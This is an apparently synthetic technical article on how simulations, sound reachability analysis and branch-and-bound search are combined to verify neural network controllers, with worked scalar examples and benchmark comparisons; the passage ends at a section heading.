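# Combining simulation with sound reachability analysis to verify neural network controllers

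## What can simulation and sound reachability analysis each establish?

Before relying on a neural network to steer a drone, car or walking robot, engineers want to know whether the system can reach a dangerous state. They can check this by simulation or by reachability analysis. Simulation runs a model of the system forward from one starting state and records its trajectory. It takes little compute and works on nearly any model, but it covers only the starting states that somebody tried. Reachability analysis starts from a whole region of states and computes a set that provably contains every trajectory from that region. However, this set is often so much larger than the set of states the system can actually reach that it overlaps the dangerous region even when no trajectory goes there. Many methods combine the two, and what a combined result guarantees depends on how the method uses the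 simulations.

The system under study is a neural feedback loop, in which a neural network computes the control input of a plant (the physical system, given by equations) from the plant's state or sensor readings. In discrete time the loop is x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where f is the plant and π is the network, and many models add a bounded disturbance. The term comes from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), and other papers use "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system" for the same thing. A typical benchmark is the unicycle car that *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) uses as its running example. The car has four state variables (two position coordinates, a steering angle and a speed), and a network with 500 hidden neurons controls the last two. It starts in a box 0.05 wide in each position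 coordinate, near (9.5, −4.5), and has 50 time steps to reach a small box around the origin.

The reachable set R_t contains all states the loop can occupy at time t when it starts anywhere in the initial set X_0. Thus R_0 = X_0, and R_{t+1} is the image of R_t under one step of the loop. The sequence of these sets over a time horizon is the reach tube. The loop is safe if no R_t intersects the unsafe set. Many specifications also require the final set to lie inside a goal region.

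Nobody can compute R_t exactly for most nonlinear loops, so tools compute an outer approximation, a set guaranteed to contain R_t. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* that if the outer approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, then neither does R_t, and the loop is safe.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, relative to the stated mathematical model. That model may differ from the original system. For example, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests its tool on continuous-time plants after converting them to discrete time, and notes that the conversion changes the closed-loop behaviour. Its proofs therefore cover the converted loop rather than the original one.

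A method is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A single pass of reachability analysis is sound but not complete. When its outer approximation touches the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the loop may still be safe. Verifiers usually recover completeness through branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, bounds each part and discards those that cannot change the answer. In practice, branch and bound runs under a time limit and returns an inconclusive result when the limit expires, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of the leading network verifiers.

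### A loop small enough to check by hand

Take the plant x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller

u = −0.5 (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

This network has two neurons. For positive x only ReLU(x) is nonzero, and for negative x only ReLU(−x) is. In both cases the formula simplifies to u = −0.5x, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x, and the true next set from the initial set [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5]. Networks of realistic size can't be simplified this way, so a tool has to bound them piece by piece, which is called bound propagation.

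Interval bound propagation computes the output range of each operation from its input ranges. For x ∈ [−1, 1], both ReLU terms lie in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 1] and u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the ranges of x and u gives x⁺ ∈ [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide as the true range.

Linear bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper linear function of the state instead of two numbers. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [a, b] with a < 0 < b, Li and colleagues give the bounds

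αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a),

valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Here a = −1 and b = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. To bound u from above, use the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

u ≤ −0.5αx + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = 0.25 − (0.25 + 0.5α)x.

Now add the plant before turning anything into a number:

x⁺ ≤ 0.25 + (0.75 − 0.5α)x.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1 − 0.5α at x = 1. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − 0.5α). Repeating the step from each new interval gives the following sets.

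| Method | Next set | Set after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−7.6, 7.6] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−0.24, 0.24] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.03125, 0.03125] |
| True reachable set | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.03125, 0.03125] |

Every row gives a sound bound. The bounds differ only in tightness, so tools such as α-CROWN tune the slopes with gradient methods. Here α = 1 happens to recover the exact answer, which rarely happens with larger networks.

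For the network alone, α = 0 is the best slope. It bounds u by [−0.5, 0.5], which is exact, while α = 1 gives [−1, 1]. For the closed loop, however, α = 1 gives the tighter reachable set, because the reachable set depends on how the controller's output changes with the state.

### Why outer approximations loosen over time

The interval result in the example is loose for this reason. Its endpoint 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = 0.5, but the controller outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. The range for u is exact, and the error enters when the plant step combines every control in that range with every state. Everett and colleagues call the resulting conservatism excessive, since outside pathological cases no controller applies both extremes at every state. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, compare the procedure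 to treating the controller as an adversary. Losing the control's dependence on the state is particularly harmful because the purpose of feedback is to correct the state. In the example the true set halves at each step while the interval set grows by half, which makes a stabilising controller appear destabilising, and after t steps the computed set is 3^t times as wide as the true set.

The same loss can happen in the plant's equations. Jafarpour and colleagues bound one function written in two algebraically equal ways and get different results. One of its components is (x₁ + x₂)², which interval arithmetic bounds by [0, 4] when both variables lie in [−1, 1]. If the component is expanded to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², the bound widens to [−2, 4], because interval arithmetic treats the three terms as independent.

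Relaxing the network also adds looseness. The linear bounds on a ReLU are exact when the neuron's input keeps one sign over the whole set and inexact when the input straddles zero. Larger sets make more neurons straddle zero, so an inflated set at one step worsens the relaxation at the next. This is why Everett and colleagues identify large initial sets as a difficulty, and why many tools split the initial set into cells and analyse each one separately. Using linear bounds and splitting, Everett's group reports sets five times less conservative than those of the earlier semidefinite-programming method, in 150 times less computation.

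Many tools can also lose precision by enclosing the state set in a new axis-aligned box after every step. This adds no error in one dimension, so the scalar example doesn't show the problem. In two dimensions, take the square [−1, 1]² and a plant that rotates the state by 45 degrees per step. The rotated square extends to √2 along each axis, so the new box is √2 times wider. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide in each direction. This is called the wrapping effect, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies it as the cause of the rapidly compounding errors in methods that chained network analysis and plant analysis directly.

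One remedy is to wait longer before reducing the set to a box. Concrete reachability, as *Closing the Loop* uses the term, computes a box at each step and discards all correlations between coordinates and between times. Symbolic reachability carries linear bounds in terms of the initial state across several steps and converts them to numbers only at the end. Its bounds are tighter but take more computation, so *Closing the Loop* uses concrete reachability by default and switches to symbolic reachability where a check fails. Another remedy is to use a more flexible shape. The tool CORA represents sets as zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric polytopes that can tilt with the flow. On the unicycle, where the set turns with the car's heading, CORA finishes in 13.3 seconds, compared with 79.1 seconds for the box-based tool from *Closing the Loop*, which has to refine more to compensate.

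The same comparison shows how much these problems still limit verification tools. It uses 12 benchmark instances from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for such tools. The specification holds in eight instances and fails in four. The new tool, CLIPPER, proves six of the eight that hold and computes reachable sets for all four that fail. CORA handles eight instances in total, and the remaining tools handle between four and seven. No tool in the table settles the 12-dimensional quadrotor problem, or even the spacecraft docking problem, which has only four state variables.

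### Proof, refutation and the gap between them

Simulating the scalar loop from −0.8, 0 and 0.6 gives the next states −0.4, 0 and 0.3. The sampled hull, which is the smallest box or convex set containing the simulated states, is [−0.4, 0.3]. The true set [−0.5, 0.5] contains this hull and lies inside the interval result [−1.5, 1.5]. The conclusions we can draw depend on where the unsafe region begins.

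| Unsafe region | Outer set [−1.5, 1.5] | Simulated states | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 2 | no overlap: proved safe | no hit | safe |
| x ≥ 1 | overlap: inconclusive | no hit | safe |
| x ≥ 0.45 | overlap: inconclusive | no hit | unsafe |
| x ≥ 0.25 | overlap: inconclusive | 0.3 hits: refuted | unsafe |

The middle two rows have the same evidence, but one loop is safe and the other is not. An overlap between the outer set and the unsafe region doesn't prove that a loop is unsafe, because the overlapping states may be artefacts of the approximation. Three simulations without a violation don't prove that it is safe either.

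The gap between the hull and the outer set measures what is still unknown. On the upper side it runs from 0.3 to 1.5. The true edge is at 0.5, so 0.2 of the gap comes from too few simulations and the other 1.0 from loose bounds. In a real problem nobody knows the true edge, so we can only shrink the gap from both ends. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 lower the upper edge of the outer set to 0.75, which proves that the system is safe in the x ≥ 1 case. A simulation from 0.95 reaches 0.475, which shows that it is unsafe in the x ≥ 0.45 case.

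In the scalar loop, every state in the sampled hull is reachable, because the loop is continuous and the initial set has no holes. In higher dimensions, the hull may include unreachable states. For example, the box around simulated states at (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes (1, 1), which might not be on any trajectory. The simulated states are still valid refutations. The box shows only that any box-shaped outer approximation must be at least that large, which helps in judging how much a tool could still tighten its approximation.

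Running more simulations makes finding a violation more likely, but rare violations can take many runs to find. Reaching x ≥ 0.45 requires a starting state of at least 0.9, which is the top 5% of the initial set, so 60 simulations from uniformly random starting states would all miss it about one time in twenty. If a violation in a four-dimensional problem required every coordinate to start in its top 5%, only about one random start in 160,000 would find it. Reachability analysis also becomes harder in higher dimensions, because it needs more computation and its bounds get looser. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry relies on sampling because it scales, even though it cannot give a formal guarantee, while reachability analysis gives that guarantee but struggles as the state dimension grows.

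### Three roles for samples

When a method combines the two, its samples can guide a proof, refute a claim, or serve as a premise of the claim.

- **Guide.** Everett and colleagues simulate random starting states and repeatedly bisect the cell whose outer approximation extends furthest beyond the simulated ones, while the final answer remains a union of soundly computed sets.
- **Refute.** In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues count a single sampled trajectory that enters the unsafe set as a witness that the avoid specification fails.
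- **Premise.** Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, take the errors of a model on 99 held-back samples, say, and use the 95th smallest as a bound that a new error from the same distribution respects with probability at least 95%.

The conclusion is probabilistic only when the samples serve as a premise. If the samples guide a proof, an unlucky random draw makes the tool split the wrong cells and waste time, but whatever it eventually proves is true. If they are used to search for a counterexample, an unlucky draw finds none and the question stays open. If they are a premise, an unlucky draw can make the bound too small, and the method may then certify something false. The probability attached to the claim is meant to limit how often this happens, though what the probability is taken over varies between methods.

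If 10,000 simulations produce no violation, they have failed to refute the claim that the system is safe. It is easy to then treat this result as a reason to call the system safe, without noticing that the simulations have become a premise in the argument for safety.

Sound analysis of later steps also does not correct errors in a set of states estimated by sampling. Suppose the hull of the sampled states, [−0.4, 0.3], is used as the set of states after one step of the scalar loop. Continuing from there with exact arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.15] for the second step. This misses part of the true set, [−0.25, 0.25], even though every calculation after the sampling is correct.

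## How do simulations decide where to split the initial set?

Splitting the initial set into cells tightens an outer approximation, because bound propagation overestimates the output less over a small box than over a large one. For interval bounds on a network, Xiang and colleagues prove that the computed output interval exceeds the true range by at most γw, where w is the width of the input box and γ is the product of the norms of the layers' weights and a limit on the slope of each activation function. Since γ is fixed after training, only smaller cells can reduce this bound.

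A grid with 128 divisions per axis has 16,384 cells in two dimensions and about two million in three, and most of them are far from the edge of the reachable set. A few simulations show roughly where that edge is, so a tool can concentrate its splitting there.

### Splitting the input of a network

The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues takes a network, an input box, a tolerance ε and a number of simulations, and proceeds as follows.

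1. Run the network on random or gridded inputs and take the sampled hull of the outputs, here a box.
2. Bound the output over the whole input box with intervals, and put that box on a work list as the first cell.
3. Take a cell off the list. If its output bound lies inside the sampled hull, accept it.
4. Otherwise, if the cell is wider than ε, bisect it, bound both halves and put them on the list.
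5. When only accepted cells and cells no wider than ε remain, return the union of their output bounds.

The saving comes from step 3. Any box that contains all the true outputs also contains the sampled hull, so a loose bound inside the hull can't make the final box larger.

The test case, which has no feedback loop, is a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robotic arm from its joint angles. With 1,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.01, the guided algorithm needed 397 intervals and 0.14 seconds. An earlier method by the same group, which splits uniformly, needed 16,384 intervals and 4.43 seconds. Both returned the same output range, which was tight enough to prove that the predicted position stays in the permitted area.

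### Why the samples cannot make the result unsound

Together, the accepted cells, the cells on the work list and the cells too small to split always cover the input box. This is true at the start, when the list holds the whole box. Bisecting a cell preserves the cover because the two halves cover the original, and moving a cell from one group to another preserves it too. Any input therefore lies in some cell, and the sound bound for that cell contains the corresponding output, so the union of the bounds contains it too. The proof doesn't use the samples, which affect only which cells the algorithm bisects, so it would still hold if an arbitrary box replaced the sampled hull.

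The published pseudocode has a mistake that breaks this argument: it removes a cell from the work list before testing it. If the cell's output bound reaches outside the hull and the cell is too small to bisect, the loop ends, and the function returns the accepted cells and those still on the list. The cell it just removed is in neither group, so its outputs are missing from the result. In the worst case, the whole input box is narrower than ε and its output bound reaches outside the hull. The function then returns the empty set, which overlaps no unsafe region, so a tool that relied on it would report any network as safe.

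An implementation must therefore add the removed cell back. It should also set small cells aside and continue, as in step 5 above, because the list may still hold large cells with loose bounds when it reaches the first small one.

### Splitting the initial set of a closed loop

Everett and colleagues extend the idea to the whole feedback loop. They simulate random initial states over the full horizon and take the hull of the sampled states at each time step. A cell is now a set of initial states, and the algorithm bounds it by computing its reach tube through the network and plant together. The algorithm accepts a cell only if its tube lies inside the sampled hull at every step.

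Their algorithm is also greedy. It always bisects the cell whose tube extends farthest outside the hull, then computes new tubes for both halves. This order matters because the user can stop at any time, for example after a fixed number of tube computations, and return the union of the current tubes. The soundness proof carries over with tubes in place of output bounds.

This pseudocode also has a mistake, though it doesn't affect safety. It stores the loose tube of the whole initial set as the first result and then only adds to it, so the returned set can never shrink. The union has to start empty for splitting to tighten the result.

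The scalar loop from the previous section, which halves its state at each step, shows how much guidance can save. Take a cell [a, a + h] with a ≥ 0. Interval bounds put the control in [−0.5(a + h), −0.5a], and adding the range of the state gives

x⁺ ∈ [0.5a − 0.5h, 0.5a + h].

The true image is [0.5a, 0.5a + 0.5h], so the bound is too wide by 0.5h on each side. Simulations from −1 and 1 give the sampled hull [−0.5, 0.5], and the cell's bound fits inside this hull when 0.5a + h ≤ 0.5.

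The first bisection cuts [−1, 1] at zero. On the positive side, [0, 1] doesn't fit, so the algorithm bisects it. The inner half [0, 0.5] fits and the outer half [0.5, 1] doesn't. After each further cut, the inner half fits and the half that touches 1 needs another cut. If we accept an excess of 1/128 over the true edge, we need h = 1/64 at the edge. The positive side then has seven cells, with widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/64. The two sides together have 14 cells, while a uniform grid needs 128. The guided search also has to bound the larger cells that it later splits, so the fairer comparison is 27 bound computations against 128.

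These simulations were ideal because they hit both edges exactly. Simulations from −0.8, 0 and 0.6 give the smaller hull [−0.4, 0.3], and the algorithm then splits down to width 1/64 wherever a cell reaches beyond that hull. It finishes with 56 cells, four times as many as before, but the outer set is still [−0.5 − 1/128, 0.5 + 1/128].

### What splitting the network alone cannot repair

Xiang and colleagues also have a closed-loop method. At each control step, it runs their splitting algorithm on the network to get a set of possible controls, then passes this whole set and the whole set of states to a reachability tool for the plant. It discards the cells before this second step, so the information about which control belongs to which state is lost.

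More cuts can't recover the precision lost in the plant step. In the scalar loop, the interval bound on the control over [−1, 1] is already exact, and simulations from ±1 give the same range, so the algorithm accepts the whole input box without cutting it. The next set is still [−1.5, 1.5] because all of the looseness comes from the plant step.

Everett and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 on a double integrator (a plant whose two states are position and velocity) controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. Their method, Reach-LP, uses linear bounds, while the earlier Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming.

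| Method | Network and plant | Error | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds on the network, then plant | separate | 654,556 | 0.023 s |
| Simulation-guided intervals, then plant | separate | 70,218 | 0.888 s |
| Reach-LP | together | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Reach-LP, 16 uniform cells | together | 34 | 0.263 s |
| Reach-SDP | together | 207 | 42.57 s |
| Reach-SDP, 16 uniform cells | together | 12 | 670.26 s |

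Reach-LP without splitting is over 40 times tighter than the simulation-guided intervals and runs about 50 times faster. When the analysis treats the network and plant together, splitting the initial set into 16 uniform cells reduces the error from 1,590 to 34.

The error is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the sampled states, minus 1. An error of 34 means the computed set has 35 times the area of that box, or about six times the width in each dimension if the excess is the same in both. The sampled box can miss reachable states, so these errors can overstate how loose the computed sets are. If the true box had twice the area of the sampled one, 34 would fall to 16.5 and 70,218 to about 35,000. The ranking of the methods would stay the same, provided they were all compared with the same sampled box.

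Splitting the initial set, rather than the network's input, helps even when the analysis inside each cell is crude, but the number of cells needed then grows with the horizon. In the scalar loop, interval bounds widen every cell by half at each step, so each extra step requires 1.5 times as many initial cells to keep the final cells at a given width. Linear bounds need only two cells, [−1, 0] and [0, 1], for any horizon, because both neurons keep their sign within each cell, which makes the bounds exact.

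Separate treatment can still yield a proof when the safety margin is large. Xiang and colleagues verified an adaptive cruise controller for five seconds after the car ahead brakes, using 100,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.1. The cars started at least 83 metres apart and the specification required about 52, so the proof could succeed even with quite loose bounds.

### How the number of cells grows with dimension

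Guidance saves less in higher dimensions. Take n independent copies of the scalar loop, with initial set [−1, 1]ⁿ and simulations that reach the corners. The sampled hull is [−0.5, 0.5]ⁿ. A cell that touches the boundary of the initial set sticks out of this hull however small it is, so an algorithm that halves every side of a failing cell must refine the whole boundary down to width h. The number of boundary cells is

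(2/h)ⁿ − (2/h − 2)ⁿ ≈ 2n (2/h)ⁿ⁻¹,

which grows as h to the power −(n−1). A uniform grid grows as h to the power −n, so guidance removes one dimension's worth of growth and leaves the rest. For h = 1/64 the counts are:

| State variables | Uniform cells | Guided cells | Guided cells on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 1,444 | 508 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 219,080 | 96,776 |
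| 4 | 268,435,456 | 34,044,496 | 16,388,080 |

This is an unfavourable case because each output reaches its extreme along an entire face of the initial set. The robotic arm did better. It needed 397 cells, compared with 1,444 for the two-dimensional copy, while a uniform partition uses 16,384 in both cases. A likely reason is that the arm's coordinates reach their extremes only near a few points.

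The number of cells also depends on which side the algorithm cuts. If it cut only the coordinate that sticks out, 14ⁿ cells would be enough here, or 38,416 in four dimensions instead of 34 million. This works because the copies don't interact. When one output depends on several inputs, it is much less obvious which side to cut.

### Splitting where the bounds grow

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the growth of the computed boxes, rather than simulations, to decide where to split. At each control step, the algorithm follows a cell's box for a fraction of the step, a tenth in the vehicle tests below, and uses the change in the box's size to extrapolate its width at the end of the step. If that width exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm goes back to the start of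 the step and splits the cell into 2ⁿ parts.

Their reason for watching growth is a bound on the distance e(t) between the edges of the box and a true trajectory. In simplified notation, and for a controller that acts continuously,

e(t) ≤ e^{ct} e(0) + ((e^{ct} − 1)/c) (ℓ_N δ_N + ℓ_w δ_w).

Here c is the worst growth rate of the box, δ_N is the error of the network bounds, δ_w is the size of the disturbance, and ℓ_N and ℓ_w measure how strongly the network error and the disturbance affect the plant. Splitting a cell reduces e(0). Recomputing the network bounds on the smaller cells reduces δ_N, but this is usually the part of the analysis that takes the most computation. The algorithm therefore has two depth limits, and cells beyond the shallower one reuse the network bounds of their parent. The disturbance term remains no matter how finely the tool splits the states.

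Unlike the greedy method, this algorithm can split at any time during the run, so a problem at step 20 doesn't force it to start with tiny cells. On a four-state vehicle, it did moderately better than uniform splitting with the same bounds. At the deeper network setting, it took 3.3 seconds instead of 4.3 and returned a volume 2% smaller. Recomputing the network bounds one level deeper reduced the volume much more, from 1.99 to 0.80 with uniform splitting.

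The same paper tests the greedy simulation-guided method on a double integrator over five steps. Each rule ran at a coarse and a fine setting. The area is that of the final reachable set.

| Splitting rule | Bounds | Coarse setting | Fine setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | interval-based | 0.079 s, area 0.10 | 0.833 s, area 0.0075 |
| Uniform | interval-based | 0.259 s, area 0.15 | 1.466 s, area 0.0090 |
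| Uniform | Reach-LP | 0.212 s, area 0.15 | 3.149 s, area 0.010 |
| Greedy, simulation-guided | Reach-LP | 0.913 s, area 0.53 | 2.164 s, area 0.088 |

The last two rows share the same bounds, so comparing them isolates the effect of the splitting rule. Simulation-guided splitting does badly: it is slower and looser than a uniform grid at the coarse setting, and about a third faster but almost nine times looser at the fine setting.

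The measure may be part of the explanation, because the table reports the area of the computed set, while the greedy rule is designed only to shrink the box around it. A double integrator's reachable set can be thin and slanted and fill little of its sampled box. The greedy method accepts any cell inside that box, however loose, and never returns to it. It also computes tubes for cells that it later replaces, so 55 tube computations leave only 28 cells. The runtimes suggest that Harapanahalli and colleagues count uniform divisions per axis, which would give the uniform grids 16 and 256 cells. On this evidence, simulation-guided splitting suits specifications that depend on the edges of a box, and a uniform grid is a strong alternative in two dimensions.

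### Splitting backward from the unsafe set

Using the sampled hull as a stopping rule can also end the splitting too early. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. The hull of the simulated positions covers both routes and the obstacle between them. A cell whose tube spans both routes may fit inside the hull, and the algorithm would then stop splitting it even though the tube overlaps the obstacle. More splits could have separated the two routes and proved the loop safe.

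The remedy is to use the specification to decide when to stop. Branch and bound does this, and so does CLIPPER, the 2026 tool from *Closing the Loop*, when it chooses where to use symbolic reachability.

Another option is to work backward from the unsafe set. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) computes an outer approximation of the backprojection set, which contains all states from which the network steers the plant into a given target. If the target is the unsafe set and no initial state lies in this approximation at any step of the horizon, the loop is safe over that horizon.

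For linear plants, the algorithm first ignores the network and finds a box containing every state from which some permitted control reaches the target. In the scalar loop, let the target be x ≥ 0.45, with controls limited to [−0.5, 0.5] and states to [−1, 1]. The box is then [−0.05, 1]. Under the actual controller, only states in [0.9, 1] reach the target, so the algorithm has to narrow the box to something close to that interval.

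The algorithm samples states from the box, simulates them under the network and takes the sampled hull of those that reach the target. It then splits the box repeatedly, each time choosing the piece farthest from this hull. It cuts the piece in half unless the piece contains samples that reached the target, in which case it places the cut so that they all stay on one side. It stops splitting a piece that is too small, or one in which no state reaches the target even under the relaxed description of the network. When it reaches its limit on the number of pieces, it computes a box around the dangerous states in each piece and encloses these boxes in one final box.

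Soundness again doesn't depend on the samples, because the pieces cover the original box and a piece with no solution under the relaxed constraints can't contain a state that reaches the target. As before, cutting inside the sampled hull would be pointless because the final box must contain the successful samples and therefore their hull.

Sampling backward can also find dangerous states more often. In the scalar example, about one in ten random states from [−0.05, 1] reaches the target, compared with one in twenty from the full initial set. But when the target is small and there are many dimensions, the samples may all miss it, leaving the algorithm with no hull to guide its cuts.

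Once it has the pieces, the algorithm solves two linear programs per state variable, per piece and per time step. With six state variables, 16 pieces and ten steps, that is 1,920 programs, although Rober and colleagues skip those that can't enlarge the box found so far. For a fixed number of pieces, the count grows only linearly with the dimension, but the number of pieces needed for a tight answer can itself grow quickly with dimension, as the number of cells does in the forward direction.

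## What do simulated points and attacks contribute to branch-and-bound verification?

Branch and bound uses a safety margin m(x), which measures how close the trajectory for input x comes to breaking the specification. The margin is positive if x satisfies the specification and zero or negative if it doesn't. For example, if a position must stay below a limit L, the margin is L minus the position. The specification holds on an input set exactly when the smallest margin over that set is positive, so verification becomes a minimisation problem.

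*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) shows how to put other specifications in this form. A linear inequality on the outputs becomes one extra layer of the network. For several inequalities, the margin is the smallest of their margins if all must hold, and the largest if one is enough.

Finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so verifiers bound it from both sides. A relaxation, such as the linear bounds from the first section, gives a lower bound on the margin over part of the input set. Evaluating the network at any input in the set gives a margin that actually occurs, so the minimum can't be higher, no matter how the tool found the input.

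### The branch-and-bound loop

The algorithm of Bunel and colleagues keeps a list of parts, which at first contains only the whole input set, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a part from the list.
2. Split it, either by cutting the range of one input or by fixing the sign of one neuron's input, which makes that ReLU linear in each half.
3. Bound the smallest margin in each new part, from below with a relaxation and from above with an evaluated point.
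4. Prune every part whose lower bound exceeds the smallest margin found so far.
5. Stop when the lowest remaining lower bound is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest margin found.

Pruning is safe because every margin in a pruned part is larger than one the tool has already found, so the minimum must be elsewhere.

For reachability, it is often easier to maximise a position than to minimise a margin. Simulations then give the lower bound and relaxations the upper bound, the reverse of their roles in minimisation. Suppose the largest simulated position is 0.48 and the initial set has three cells, with upper bounds 0.47, 0.56 and 0.51. The tool prunes the first cell because no trajectory from it can reach 0.48. The true maximum then lies in [0.48, 0.56].

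| Position must stay below | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no cell can exceed 0.56 | proved |
| 0.45 | a simulation reached 0.48 | refuted |
| 0.5 | simulated up to 0.48, bounded by 0.56 | undecided |

If a further simulation reaches 0.52, the tool can also prune the cell with bound 0.51, which leaves only one cell and narrows the bracket to [0.52, 0.56]. Better points therefore save work in exact optimisation even when they don't settle a requirement.

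Simulations contribute much less when the question is only whether the position stays below 0.5. The tool can then discard any cell with an upper bound below 0.5, whatever the simulations have found. Bunel and colleagues implement this by setting the best margin to zero at the start. A simulation that raises the highest position found from 0.48 to 0.495 then prunes nothing, while one that reaches 0.52 ends the search with a counterexample. If the system is safe, no counterexample exists, so simulations cannot remove any cells from the list. They can still affect which cell the tool examines next and where it cuts.

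An error in the simulator would invalidate only the lower end of the bracket. If the simulator returns 0.54 instead of 0.48, the tool wrongly prunes the cell with bound 0.51 and returns [0.54, 0.56]. The upper end is still correct, because everything the tool discarded was bounded by 0.54. But the tool would report a violation of a 0.5 limit that may well hold.

### Gradient attacks as a source of points

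Random simulations seldom land near the extremes. A gradient attack starts from a random input and moves it step by step towards smaller margins:

x ← clip(x − η · sign(∇m(x))).

Here η is the step size, ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, and clipping moves any coordinate that has left the input box back to the box's nearest edge. Every point in the sequence is a valid input, so the smallest margin among them is an upper bound on the minimum. This method is called projected gradient descent, and tools usually run it from several starting points.

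The running example of Bunel and colleagues is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs in [−2, 2] and the output

y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂),

which must stay above −5. The margin is y + 5. Since y equals −|x₁ + x₂|, its lowest value is −4 and the smallest margin is 1.

An attack that starts at (1, 0.5) increases both inputs until it reaches (2, 2), where the margin is 1. An attack that starts at (1, −1) stays there, at a margin of 5, because both ReLUs have input zero and software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero.

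Interval analysis bounds each ReLU output between 0 and 4, which only guarantees a margin of at least −3, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ gives two halves. In each half, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 4, so the margin is at least 1. This proves the property without using the attack. Together with this bound, the attack shows that 1 is the exact minimum, so further splitting could not improve the bound.

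A failed attack doesn't let a tool prune anything. The tool can run attacks before any splitting, which the next section examines, or on individual parts during the search.

### Searching the most suspicious parts first

If a counterexample exists, the order of the search can decide whether the tool finds it after ten parts or ten thousand. Two methods from 2025 use the failed bounds to choose this order: ABONN, from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, and Oliva, from Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Both give each unresolved part the score

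λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of splits that produced the part, K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the part's negative lower bound and p_min scales it. The idea is that a part is more suspicious if its bound is far below zero, or if it still fails after many splits have removed much of the relaxation error. With the default λ = 0.5, the bound does most of the sorting. In a network with 3,172 neurons, a part at depth 20 gets about 0.003 from its depth and up to 0.5 from its bound.

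ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours high-scoring branches but adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. Oliva has a greedy version that always picks the highest-scoring branch and another based on simulated annealing, which often chooses at random early on and becomes greedier over time. Like the splitting rules in the previous section, these search strategies do not affect soundness.

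Both papers test whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel may change slightly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Each experiment covers five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each tool solved.

| Experiment | Breadth-first search | α,β-CROWN | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
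| ABONN, MNIST (216 problems) | 154 | 139 | 149 |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 (336) | 76 | 110 | 248 |
| Oliva, MNIST (178) | 161 | 131 | 162 greedy, 152 annealing |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 (512) | 115 | 176 | 377 greedy, 358 annealing |

The comparison with breadth-first search is more informative because that baseline uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less fair because α,β-CROWN is designed to use a graphics processor, and both papers describe a test machine with an eight-core processor but mention no graphics processor.

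The guided order brings large gains on CIFAR-10 and almost none on MNIST. Over all five networks, greedy Oliva is 2.2 times as fast as breadth-first search at the median, 7.3 times on average and 81 times at best. At worst, it takes about 50 times as long (a speedup of 0.02). The ABONN paper's abstract gives a maximum speedup of 24.7 on CIFAR-10, but its results section reports speedups of around 20 to 80.

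The search order shouldn't matter much on a safe problem, since the tool has to prove every part safe anyway. Fukuda and colleagues report results separately for safe and violated problems on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST, ABONN is faster on violated problems and about equal on safe ones. On CIFAR-10, it is also faster on safe problems, which surprised them. They suspect that the search order changes which neurons the tool splits. If each split depended only on the part itself, the final tree for a safe problem would be the same in any order.

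### Choosing the next split from a spurious counterexample

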